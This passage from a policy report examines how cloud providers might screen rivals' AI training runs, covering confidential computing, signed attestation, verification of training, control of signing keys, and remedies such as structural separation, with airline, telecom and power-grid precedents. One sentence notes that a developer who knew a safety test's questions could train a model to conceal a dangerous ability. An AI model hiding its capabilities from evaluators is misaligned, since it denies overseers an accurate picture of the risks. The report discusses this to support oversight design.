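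The signed total would cover only jobs that included the counting program, and a developer could run another job without it, so a regulator would have to compare the statements with the provider's billing records. In the earlier dispute, a developer said that 15,000 chips were serving users. Signed statements could show that those chips had loaded only the software for serving users, which might settle the dispute in minutes.

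Someone would have to read that software in advance, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Even then, people could disagree about what the software was being used for, because reinforcement learning also uses serving software.

Hardware could also prove that a developer had run a required safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer, and reveal only the result. A developer who knew the questions could train the model to do well on them or to conceal a dangerous ability. Researchers have already built a prototype with existing confidential computing. Chantasantitam and colleagues also produced signed results for a standard general-knowledge exam, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. This added up to about 11 percent to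 the running time.

For a rival developer, the main benefit would be fewer questions from the provider. If the developer could answer a false alarm with a signed statement, it wouldn't have to explain its plans to a competitor, and the provider would have a weaker excuse for a five-week review. Sending the statement to a neutral screener would be better still. But the provider could still dispute the evidence or switch off the machines, and encryption wouldn't prevent either.

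### What the provider still sees

The provider still assigns the chips, bills for the hours and runs the power supply and the network. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't increase power use, and sometimes reduced it because the chips spent longer waiting for data. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected training from its power signal, which would probably remain in confidential mode because their method needs only a meter outside the machines that takes two readings a second. Encryption hides what the chips send each other but not how much.

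Confidential mode removes some of the measurements taken inside the machine. It disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools and restricts precise timers, because both could leak information. This should make it harder for a provider to guess a model's design, but it also removes tools that the developer's own engineers use to find out why a job is running slowly.

Even with confidential computing, the provider can follow the size and timing of a rival's run, so the developer would still need firewalls and rules on data use to protect its schedule. Confidential computing protects the training data, the code and the finished model better. It backs the provider's contractual promise not to look at them with a technical barrier, which helps against a dishonest employee.

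### From eight chips to thousands

Confidential mode made training 10 to 13 percent slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests on a single machine with eight Blackwell chips, and 24 percent slower when the job used 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the chips, and Asad and Grunseid don't expect better software to remove it. They work for Confidential.ai, so they probably don't want to exaggerate the slowdown.

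If the same 10 to 13 percent applied to the earlier example of 60,000 chips for 90 days, at $2 per chip-hour, the run would take 9 to 12 days longer and cost an extra $26 to $34 million. The developer would bear that expense on every run, and it is about equal to the value of the chip time lost in the earlier ten-day suspension. It would not be worth paying if the developer were worried only about delay, but it might be worth paying to keep a model's weights from being stolen.

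The slowdown could be much greater in a run on 60,000 chips, which would fill 7,500 of these machines and have to send data between them. Large runs normally send data straight from a chip's memory to the network. Confidential mode blocked this on Asad and Grunseid's system, so data would have to go through the processors at both ends. They didn't measure the effect. A new standard for connecting devices securely should eventually make this detour unnecessary, but it needs hardware and drivers that their system didn't have.

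Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, goes further by encrypting all the links in a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. VentureBeat calls it the first system to do this for a whole rack. Nvidia lists confidential computing as a feature of the Vera processor but not of its predecessor, Grace, so much recent equipment will lack it. Rubin was in production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

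Even so, 60,000 chips would fill more than 800 racks. The summary of a conference talk by two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), mentions a solution for linking several machines, but also lists problems the industry still has to solve, including how to prove that dozens of separate parts belong to one trusted system and that nobody has swapped any of them.

Confidential inference is much further along than confidential training, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than are needed to train it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service that Microsoft sells on Azure and a design that Anthropic has published. The slowdown varies widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that one chip produced 18 to 21 percent less text in confidential mode, depending on the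 model. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on newer chips to between 1 and 3 percent, but only after changing software that had caused a loss of 30 to 40 percent in its standard form.

### Checking a run without special chips

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in theory use one to prove facts about a training run without anyone having to trust a chipmaker. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before.

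Liu and Sharma (2026) report in *Training Witnesses* that one such method takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the method would take about 28 hours per update for a trillion-parameter model, and a training run makes many thousands of updates.

Liu and Sharma's own method needs far less computation because it checks only some updates. Their software records fingerprints of the model and the data at every update, in a log that nobody can edit undetected. It then repeats a random sample of updates to see whether the results match. Suppose it repeats 1 percent of them and a developer has inserted 500 false ones. In a simplified version of the calculation, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

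This made training up to 19 percent slower for a model with 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma designed the method to make research papers easier to check, so it verifies what data went into a model but not whether the developer secretly trained another one. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the log.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise in which ordinary AI chips do the training and a protected processor later repeats parts of it. That would reduce the need for confidential AI chips, but the verifier would still have to trust the maker of the processor.

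A chip that counted its own calculations would be simpler for a regulator to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no working prototypes of a secure version. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. The same paper cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, which would then take another four years to become common. If work started now, secure counters would become common between 2032 and 2034.

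### Who holds the keys?

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that controls the signing key. Wilson (2026), an Amazon engineer, says in the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

| Chip | What it offers | Whose key | The key holder's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, Blackwell and Rubin | Confidential mode, on sale at several clouds | Nvidia's, plus Intel's or AMD's for the processor | Sells chips to most labs and invests in some |
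| Google TPU | Protection for Google's own AI services | Google's | Competes through Gemini |
| Amazon Trainium | Signed checks of the software on the machine | Amazon's | Competes through Nova |

In September 2025, AWS extended its signed software checks to machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the checks rely on statements that come from Nitro, Amazon's system for running its servers, and that Amazon signs under its own root certificate. The checks cover the software a customer installs on the machine, so they don't directly show what a Trainium chip calculated.

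Amazon says it has built no way for its employees to get into these machines, including those with Trainium chips (AWSInsider, 2024). Wilson adds that an outside security firm reviewed the design in 2023, that Amazon's contracts include the restriction, and that a computer-checked proof of 330,000 lines covers the software separating one customer from another. This is better evidence than most companies provide. But the proof covers only that software, so it can't stop whoever controls the key from signing a false statement.

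Google's system is more closed. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes protected TPUs that handle personal data for Google's own AI products. The servers prove their identity with Google's Titan security chip and an internal store of keys, and Google checks them against its own reference values. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on an outside review that included the TPU platform, and Google plans to let experts inspect more of the evidence. The document doesn't offer the system for customers' training runs. If Google did extend it to them, Anthropic would be relying on a competitor for the chips, the data center and the proof of the servers' identity.

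The weakness is more serious when Google trains Gemini, because a regulator would receive a statement about Google's own run, produced by Google's chip and signed with Google's key.

Nvidia is more independent, but not neutral. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it is also an investor in OpenAI. But it sells chips to nearly every lab and cloud company, and one forged statement could lose it far more business than it would gain from helping a single lab. Microsoft's latest chip, Maia 200, is for inference (Microsoft (2026)), so training on Azure probably depends mostly on Nvidia. A rival developer is therefore in a better position on Azure than on TPUs or Trainium. Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips in confidential mode, which *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala (2026)) presents mainly as a service for inference and fine-tuning. A developer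 that switched to them would lose the TPU capacity it had signed up for.

In 2026 Apple began running some of its AI features on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, with safeguards that make it less dependent on any one company. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that parts which could leak users' data need statements from at least two independent suppliers. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the machines involved, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A screening law could require something similar, with a second key held by a company or public body that has no stake in an AI lab. Without such a law, developers would have to negotiate these protections themselves, and few have Apple's bargaining power.

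A second key wouldn't solve the problem of physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't try to protect their system against physical attacks on the hardware or leaks through signals such as timing. Those are reasonable limits for a research prototype, but a cloud company keeps the machines its rival uses in its own building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, because nobody can make hardware impossible to break into. That standard seems adequate for Amazon or Google if someone inspects the machines, since either company would have a great deal to lose if an inspector found a broken seal on a competitor's machine.

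## Should cloud platforms be separated from AI labs?

Screening alone probably doesn't justify separating cloud platforms from AI labs, unless the law lets providers decide for themselves when a training run must stop. Separation would remove a cloud company's motive to delay a rival to protect its own models, which a firewall can't do. But it would mean breaking up some of the largest companies in the world, and the cloud company would still have reasons to be lenient with its best customers.

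### Four remedies

An equal-terms rule leaves ownership as it is but requires the cloud company to give every customer, including its own AI lab, the same prices, place in the queue and speed of review for similar jobs. Functional separation also keeps the common owner, but makes the platform a separate unit with its own managers and accounts, and the lab becomes one of its customers. A limit on investments makes cloud companies sell their shares in outside labs. Structural separation bans any company from owning both a cloud platform and an AI lab.

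| Remedy | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | Azure treats MAI's jobs like similar jobs from OpenAI or Anthropic | Google Cloud does the same for Gemini's jobs | AWS does the same for Nova's jobs |
| Functional separation | Azure gets its own board and accounts; MAI rents from it | Google Cloud gets its own board, accounts and data centres; Gemini rents from it | AWS gets its own board and accounts; the Nova team works outside it and rents from it |
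| Limit on investments | Sells its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic; keeps MAI | Sells its 13.4% of Anthropic; keeps Gemini | Sells its 14.6% of Anthropic, its convertible notes and any OpenAI shares; keeps Nova |
| Structural separation | Gives up either Azure or MAI and its stakes in labs | Gives up either Google Cloud or Gemini and its stake | Gives up either AWS or Nova and its stakes |

Functional separation would be hardest for Google, because Gemini, Google's search engine and outside customers all depend on the same data centres and TPUs.

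A limit on investments, used alone, could make obstruction more likely. It would remove Amazon's reason to be lenient with Anthropic, but also its main reason not to harm Anthropic. In the earlier worked example, selling the stake would reduce the amount Amazon would need to gain for interference to be worthwhile from $1.3 billion to $0.8 billion. OpenAI would benefit from the limit, though, because Google would no longer profit through its stake in Anthropic when OpenAI had setbacks.

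Campaigners have proposed combining separation with other measures. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes proposals to keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models and to bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for independent cloud companies and a regulator to enforce fair terms.

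### The Vanderbilt proposal

The most detailed plan is *How to Regulate the Cloud*, which Ramzanali wrote for a Vanderbilt University policy group in September 2025. An appendix lists each cloud company's interests in chips, models and applications. Microsoft, for instance, designed its Maia chip with OpenAI, invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, spent $650 million on a deal to hire the staff of another lab, Inflection, and sells a chatbot based on OpenAI's models. Amazon paid $350 million for the company that now designs its AI chips. Google's parent paid $650 million for DeepMind, whose work partly underlies Gemini. In a later article, Ramzanali (2025) contrasts these overlapping interests with the early internet boom, when internet companies and the firms building their networks belonged to separate industries.

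Most of the appendix shows that conflicts exist, but not that they have caused harm. The main text has a more worrying example from the FTC's study of AI partnerships, in which one hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could supply a large AI partner. A small developer would fear similar treatment from a cloud company that had to screen its training runs, though this case occurred without any screening duty. Because the hyperscaler was favouring a partner rather than its own lab, a ban on in-house labs alone wouldn't have prevented this.

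The plan includes a sample bill that would bar cloud providers, starting twelve months after it became law, from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or online software. A provider could still use AI to improve its own operations. Cloud providers couldn't share directors or staff with those businesses. The bill sets no minimum size, so it would also cover Oracle, which sells a great deal of online software.

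The bill's wording would have some odd results. The bill defines control as holding 25 percent or more of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats, or otherwise having the power to direct it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is below 25 percent and would stay below it even if Amazon converted all its notes. The bill defines a "beneficial interest" as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon probably has such access today, but if it gave that up, it might be able to keep its shares and would then still have a reason to overlook a violation by Anthropic. Read literally, the bill would also stop AWS from selling access to Claude, because that makes an AI model available to customers. Anthropic relies heavily on these sales, so lawmakers would need to add an exception for reselling other companies' models.

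The bill doesn't cover private clouds, which are computers that a company runs only for itself. Google could therefore sell its rental business and keep enough data centres to train Gemini. That would end its conflict of interest as a host, but no outside provider could then screen Gemini.

A separate section on neutrality is more useful for screening. It would ban discrimination between "similarly situated" customers in access, price or quality of service, and would count the provider's own businesses as customers. Providers couldn't favour affiliated companies when chips are scarce, or use private information about customers for business decisions unrelated to running the cloud. They would have to publish their rules for refusing service. A provider that reviewed a rival's run much more slowly than its own lab's identical run would probably break this law. Injured customers could sue for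 three times their losses. In the earlier example of a ten-day suspension, damages for the idle chips alone would be $87 million instead of $29 million.

Ramzanali also recommends know-your-customer checks as a national security measure, and doesn't mention any tension between them and competition. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* likewise lists them alongside structural separation among six policies that would work well together. The bill happens to avoid most of the tension, because it would give the Commerce Department 90 days to finish its January 2024 rule on identifying foreign customers but have it remove the requirement to report large training runs. Ramzanali cites objections that these reports didn't address proven risks and would be hard to administer, but doesn't mention that they would give a cloud company information about its competitors.

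If Congress combined this bill with Microsoft's broader screening plan, the tension would return. The neutrality section would help, but it has no rule for comparing customers whose training runs carry different risks, so a provider could argue that a rival's unusual run wasn't "similarly situated" to its own.

### Airline booking systems

In the early 1980s, most U.S. travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a study by Congress's audit office, found that agents booked about 60 percent of flights, and that American's and United's systems handled 70 percent of the domestic revenue that agents booked. Other airlines had to sell through their competitors' systems. The owners listed their own flights first, loaded their own fares more promptly and charged direct competitors higher fees. According to *Distribution at American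 Airlines*, American reported that the first 200 agencies to install its system brought it $20.1 million of extra revenue a year, a 500 percent return on its investment.

In 1984 the airline regulator let airlines keep their reservation systems but banned biased displays and discriminatory fees, and required owners to share the systems' booking data at a reasonable cost. American and United responded by charging every airline the same fee, which was several times what some had paid before. Under an equal-price rule, a cloud company could likewise charge every AI lab the same high price, because its own lab's payments would stay within the company.

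In 2003 the Department of Justice reviewed almost two decades of these rules. It concluded that the bans on bias had generally worked and had been fairly easy to enforce, but that the rules meant to weaken the systems' market power had failed. The number of systems fell from six in 1984 to four by 1990.

Even the successful rules took time to work. In 1988, four years after the rules began, the booking systems' owners still estimated that bias added 9 to 15 percent to the airline revenue booked through their systems, or about $900 million to $1.5 billion. GAO found that some differences in reliability were hard to observe because the owner's reservations and the booking system shared hardware and software. Regulators revised the rules in 1992 and were still handling complaints about displays years later. The Federal Register (1997) mentions a change to the Apollo system that allegedly benefited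 United, one of its main owners.

The airlines eventually gave up the systems without being ordered to. American's system became independent in 2000, and the last US owners sold theirs in 2003. The Justice Department thought the bans on bias might be part of the reason, presumably because a system that couldn't favour its owner was worth less to an airline. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) then ended most of the rules, mainly because US airlines no longer controlled any system.

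This is encouraging for equal-terms rules, but favoritism is much harder to spot in safety reviews. A travel agent could see on screen whose flights came first, while a developer waiting for a review can't see how quickly the provider would have cleared its own lab.

### BT and Openreach

British Telecom (BT) owned nearly all the telephone lines running to British homes, and competed with the broadband companies that needed to use them. Rivals complained of poor service and slow access. In 2005 BT agreed to functional separation to avoid a wider competition investigation, and in January 2006 it opened Openreach, a unit with its own management that ran the local network. Openreach had to supply BT's retail business and its rivals with the same products, at the same prices, through the same systems and on the same timescales. A board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance.

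The number of BT lines connected to rivals' own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later. Separation doesn't explain all of the increase, because the regulator, Ofcom, had also pushed down the price of using the lines, and demand for broadband was growing quickly. But rivals clearly became willing to invest in equipment that depended on BT's network.

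Delays remained a problem. Openreach owed other telecoms companies compensation when it installed business lines late, but it could extend a deadline if they agreed. Between January 2013 and December 2014, it wrongly assumed that they had agreed and so underpaid them. Ofcom fined BT £42 million in March 2017, and Openreach estimated that it would pay about £300 million in compensation. The case shows that a unit under close supervision could misuse an exception to its deadlines for two years, though it doesn't establish that Openreach was slow on purpose to help BT. A screening law that let a provider pause its deadlines while it waited for answers would invite the same abuse.

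Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's strategy and budget. BT agreed to make Openreach a separate company with its own board and about 30,000 transferred employees. It completed the move in 2018 and still owns Openreach. Ofcom had considered a full break-up but judged that legal separation would achieve most of the benefits sooner and at lower cost.

Cloud companies could copy much of this design, especially the requirement to serve every customer through the same systems and on the same timescales. The design would be harder to apply to AI training. Ofcom could compare average delivery times because telephone lines are standard products and Openreach handled millions of them, whereas a hyperscaler might host only 20 frontier runs a year.

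### Independent grid operators

Firewalls still left American grid owners room to favour their own power stations, so federal regulators also encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent operators. The power company still owns the lines and earns money from them, but the operator decides who can connect and which power stations run, and has no stake in any of them. These operators now serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand.

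The economists Erin Mansur and Matthew White estimated that several Midwestern companies' move into PJM, the largest of these operators, in 2004 saved well over $100 million a year, against a one-off cost of about $40 million. Steve Cicala, another economist, compared regions across the country between 1999 and 2012 and found that moving to organised power markets cut the cost of generating electricity by about 5 percent. Both studies measure the combined effect of better trading between regions and the operators' independence, so they don't show how much discrimination the operators prevented.

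Independent operators have no reason to favour one generator over another, but they also have long queues, which can delay every generator. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from its request to connect, compared with less than two for projects completed in 2008. PJM largely stopped processing new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog.

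In cloud computing, an independent operator would allocate the chips and carry out any order to stop a run, while Amazon or Google would still own the data centers and collect the rent. No one seems to have worked out such a plan. It would remove the provider's control over its rivals without forcing a sale, but cloud providers compete partly on how well they run their machines, and customers might lose the benefits of that competition. A neutral screener that decides cases and leaves daily operations to the provider would interfere much less.

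### Could labs manage without hyperscaler money?

AI developers have used hyperscalers' investment to pay for computing they couldn't otherwise afford. Anthropic made this argument in the US government's search monopoly case against Google. In November 2024 the Justice Department and several states proposed banning Google from owning stakes in competing AI products, which would have forced it to sell its shares in Anthropic. Tech Monitor reports that Anthropic told the court the sale could benefit OpenAI and Microsoft. In the filing, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic warned that a forced sale would damage its ability to "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier".

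The plaintiffs dropped the demand in March 2025. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites evidence that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs instead asked that Google give 30 days' notice of new AI investments, including ones too small to require notice under ordinary merger law.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused that as well. He wrote in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the remedy didn't fit Google's violation, which hadn't involved an anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture. He also refused to stop Google from favouring its own products, partly because its competitors distribute their AI in the same way. The court never decided whether Google should have to sell its Anthropic shares,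 because the plaintiffs had already withdrawn that request. An appeal of the remedies followed, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*.

The ruling makes it unlikely that the search case could be used to separate Google from Anthropic. A government would need a new law or a case about the investments themselves. There is precedent for such a case. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors, a major customer, was illegal because it might shut out other suppliers. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to give up the shares, after a lower court had let it keep them without voting rights. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are also non-voting, but that may not be enough if the financial interest itself is the problem.

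Anthropic's argument about capital is weaker than it was in 2025, because the company has since listed its shares and can raise money from the public. Amazon's and Google's holdings were together worth about $309 billion at the listing price, more than two and a half times what Anthropic raised from the listing and the private sale, so selling them quickly could badly depress the price. But the owners could sell over several years, or distribute the shares to their own shareholders, as du Pont mostly did. A ban would do more harm to a new lab that can't yet raise billions elsewhere. Lawmakers could exempt small stakes that carry no access to private information.

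### Would separation raise costs?

A company that designs its own chips, data centres and models can fit them to one another. Google develops TPUs with Gemini in mind, and can change either when engineers find a bottleneck. This probably saves money, but there don't seem to be any good public figures for how much.

Separate companies can achieve some of these savings by contract. For example, Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips and helps design them, and it also uses Google's. The example is imperfect because Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. The Vanderbilt bill would also let a cloud company keep its chip business, so Trainium could stay with AWS and TPUs with Google Cloud.

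A separated lab would have to pay its former owner's profit margin on the chips it rented. Renting 60,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $259 million. If a fifth of that were profit, Gemini's developers would pay about $52 million more for each such run after separating from Google. This would mostly transfer money between two companies rather than waste resources, but it would give the lab a reason to build its own data centres, where no cloud provider would screen its training runs.

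The break-up would be expensive and slow. AWS produces about 60 percent of Amazon's operating profit. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982, so the Vanderbilt bill's 12 months looks very optimistic. Ramzanali replies that investors might value the separate companies more highly, and that a standalone cloud company could win customers who don't want to rent from a competitor. That may be right, but if the gains were large and certain, at least one of the three companies would probably have tried it.

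### The largest customer

An independent cloud company would still have a reason to favour its biggest customers. When the airlines sold their booking systems, the Justice Department warned that an independent system's owner could sell biased treatment to the airline that paid most. It also reported that the companies running the systems seemed to be planning this already. OpenAI or Anthropic could press a cloud company for similar favours by asking for priority whenever chips were short, perhaps without mentioning a competitor.

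Separation could also make a provider less willing to report violations. In the earlier worked example, with every provider under the same duty, staying silent about a customer's violation was more profitable than reporting it unless the expected penalty was more than $0.1 billion. That threshold was low partly because the provider's own lab gained $1 billion from the customer's trouble. A separated provider has no lab to benefit, so it considers only the $0.6 billion it expects to lose by annoying the customer. The expected penalty for silence would have to be six times as high to make reporting the better choice.

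The best reply is to keep equal-terms rules after separation and penalize platforms that sell special treatment. The Vanderbilt bill includes both separation and equal-terms rules. In the case of airline reservation systems, by contrast, regulators let most of the rules expire and kept the ban on biased displays for only six more months.

### Matching the remedy to the duty

If screening means only identity checks, an equal-terms rule is proportionate. The rule would set a deadline for each check and ban providers from using customers' answers to compete, similar to the ban the EU is imposing on Amazon and Microsoft. Identity checks give a provider little new power over a well-known customer, and a firewall around the identity files would protect a start-up's secrets at a tiny fraction of the cost of a break-up.

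If providers must also monitor training runs and report suspicious ones, functional separation becomes easier to justify. The people reading a rival's telemetry shouldn't answer to managers who are responsible for the company's own models. Openreach's experience suggests setting up a separate board and budget at the start rather than 12 years later. Functional separation is also a reasonable precaution if a provider may stop a run only on a neutral body's order, because the provider can still be slow to restart the chips.

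A provider that could stop a run on its own judgement would need much stronger controls. Structural separation is the only one of the four remedies that removes the provider's interest in protecting its own models, but the provider would still need equal-terms rules and heavy penalties for ignoring violations. Limits on investments would be needed in addition to separation. Giving the decision to a neutral body, or moving the very largest runs to a national laboratory as Smith suggested, would be far cheaper and quicker than separation.

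There may be good reasons unrelated to screening to separate cloud companies from AI labs, such as high switching costs or the treatment of start-ups when chips are scarce. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk on regulating AI with established methods, Ramzanali recommends structural separation only "if necessary", alongside interoperability and non-discrimination rules. The case for separation depends mostly on how the cloud market normally works, and a screening duty adds little to it if a neutral body holds the power to stop a run.
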